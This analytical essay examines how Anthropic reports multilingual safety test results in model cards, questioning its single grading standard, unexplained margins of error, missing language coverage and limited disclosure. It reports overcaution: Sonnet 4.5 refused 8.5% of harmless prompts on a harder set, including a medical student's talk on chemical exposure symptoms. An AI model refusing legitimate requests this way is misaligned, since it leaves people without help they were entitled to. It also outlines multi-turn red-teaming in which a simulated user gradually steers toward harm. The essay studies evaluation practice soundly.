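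In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use, because it grades strictly to find more kinds of failure. But countries disagree about this kind of answer. In Canada, which allows supervised injection sites, health workers give similar advice, while elsewhere it might be illegal or widely offensive. A large part of the difference between two models' multilingual scores therefore depends on Anthropic's choice of a single standard for all seven languages. The copyright prompt about "The Waste Land" had a similar problem on a much smaller scale.

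The margin of error for Fable 5.1 is also puzzling because it is much wider than the one for Opus 5 in the same table, at 0.73 points compared with 0.16. By the usual formula for a 95% margin, which assumes independent answers, these figures imply about 3,600 answers from Fable 5.1 and roughly 50,000 from Opus 5. Anthropic may have collected far fewer answers from Fable 5.1 or calculated its margin differently, for example by allowing for the similarity between translations of the same prompt. No explanation or number of prompts accompanies the table.

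### Harder tests

In February, Anthropic also tried a harder test. Because recent models passed nearly all the handwritten prompts, it used a language model to generate 140,000 prompts, all in English, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless ones in each of 14 areas. It made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting.

On the harder set, the results for harmful prompts changed little, but Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of harmless requests. On the handwritten set, it had refused only 0.04% of them in English and at most 0.14% in any other language. It treated a long, detailed explanation as a sign that the user was trying to deceive it, and refused to help a user who claimed to be a medical student prepare a talk on the symptoms of chemical exposure.

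Readers who saw only the seven-language results would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever refused a reasonable request. On the harder English prompts, it refused about 200 times as often as those results indicated. The card has only the easier test's results for the other six languages, so a Hindi-speaking medical student who explained the same assignment at length might have met the same refusal, or a worse one.

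Models also show weaknesses in long conversations. Anthropic tests this by having a Claude model play a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm, following instructions from Anthropic's policy experts. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Opus 5 on the API gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of conversations (±9 points). On claude.ai, it behaved appropriately throughout 90% of conversations. The tests have different grading rules, and a conversation offers more chances to fail, so the drop from single messages to conversations doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

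Anthropic labels its results for single messages "all tested languages", but it names no languages for the conversations, the test on which its models do worst. This omission is important because the failures in African languages that Onuoha and colleagues describe also came mostly in longer exchanges.

Opus 5 gave harmless answers to all 300 harmful prompts in Anthropic's election test, which were based on patterns in real use. The true rate of harmful answers to similar prompts is therefore probably below 1%. But it is also unclear how widely this result applies, because rumours about voting depend heavily on the country, and Anthropic doesn't specify in its description of the test which countries or languages the prompts cover.

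### Private prompts and public composition

Developers have good reasons to keep their prompts private. Published prompts can end up in training data, which is why MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate confidential. Publishing disguised requests that work would also help people get harmful answers.

Cost is a weaker reason for leaving languages out. Translating all 140,000 of Anthropic's harder prompts into six more languages would produce 840,000 prompts to check. But a random sample of 2,000 harmless prompts in Hindi would be enough to measure a refusal rate of 8.5% to within about 1.2 points. Native speakers would still have to check the translations, but there would be far fewer of them.

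Röttger and colleagues argue for more open and standardised tests because these would allow meaningful comparisons between models and reward developers for making safer ones. They also propose shared protocols for running tests, which would help even where the prompts stay secret. Public benchmarks are not yet standardised either. The nine that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one benchmark.

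Some of the tests Anthropic uses are already public. It still reports results on BBQ, and it has published its test of political even-handedness, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts with opposing viewpoints. For harmful requests, where publication carries more risk, it could disclose what the set contains without releasing the prompts. For each language, readers need the number of different requests, the shares that people wrote, translated or generated with a model, the dialects and countries covered, the grader's error rates and the model's results.

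Even the method currently takes some effort to trace. Anthropic describes its method for Fable 5.1 as largely the same as for Opus 5. The Opus 5 card refers readers to the Sonnet 5 card, which refers them to the Fable 5 card. A short table in every card would save readers this search and show changes in the test.

Publishing results by language could show attackers which language to use. This risk is real when a model has a severe weakness, and a developer could reasonably fix such a weakness before publishing the figure. But an attacker can try several languages in a few minutes, while a health ministry choosing a chatbot would need thousands of prompts and people to grade the answers. In February, Anthropic published results in seven languages for four of its models without releasing the prompt set, so it evidently thought the risk acceptable.
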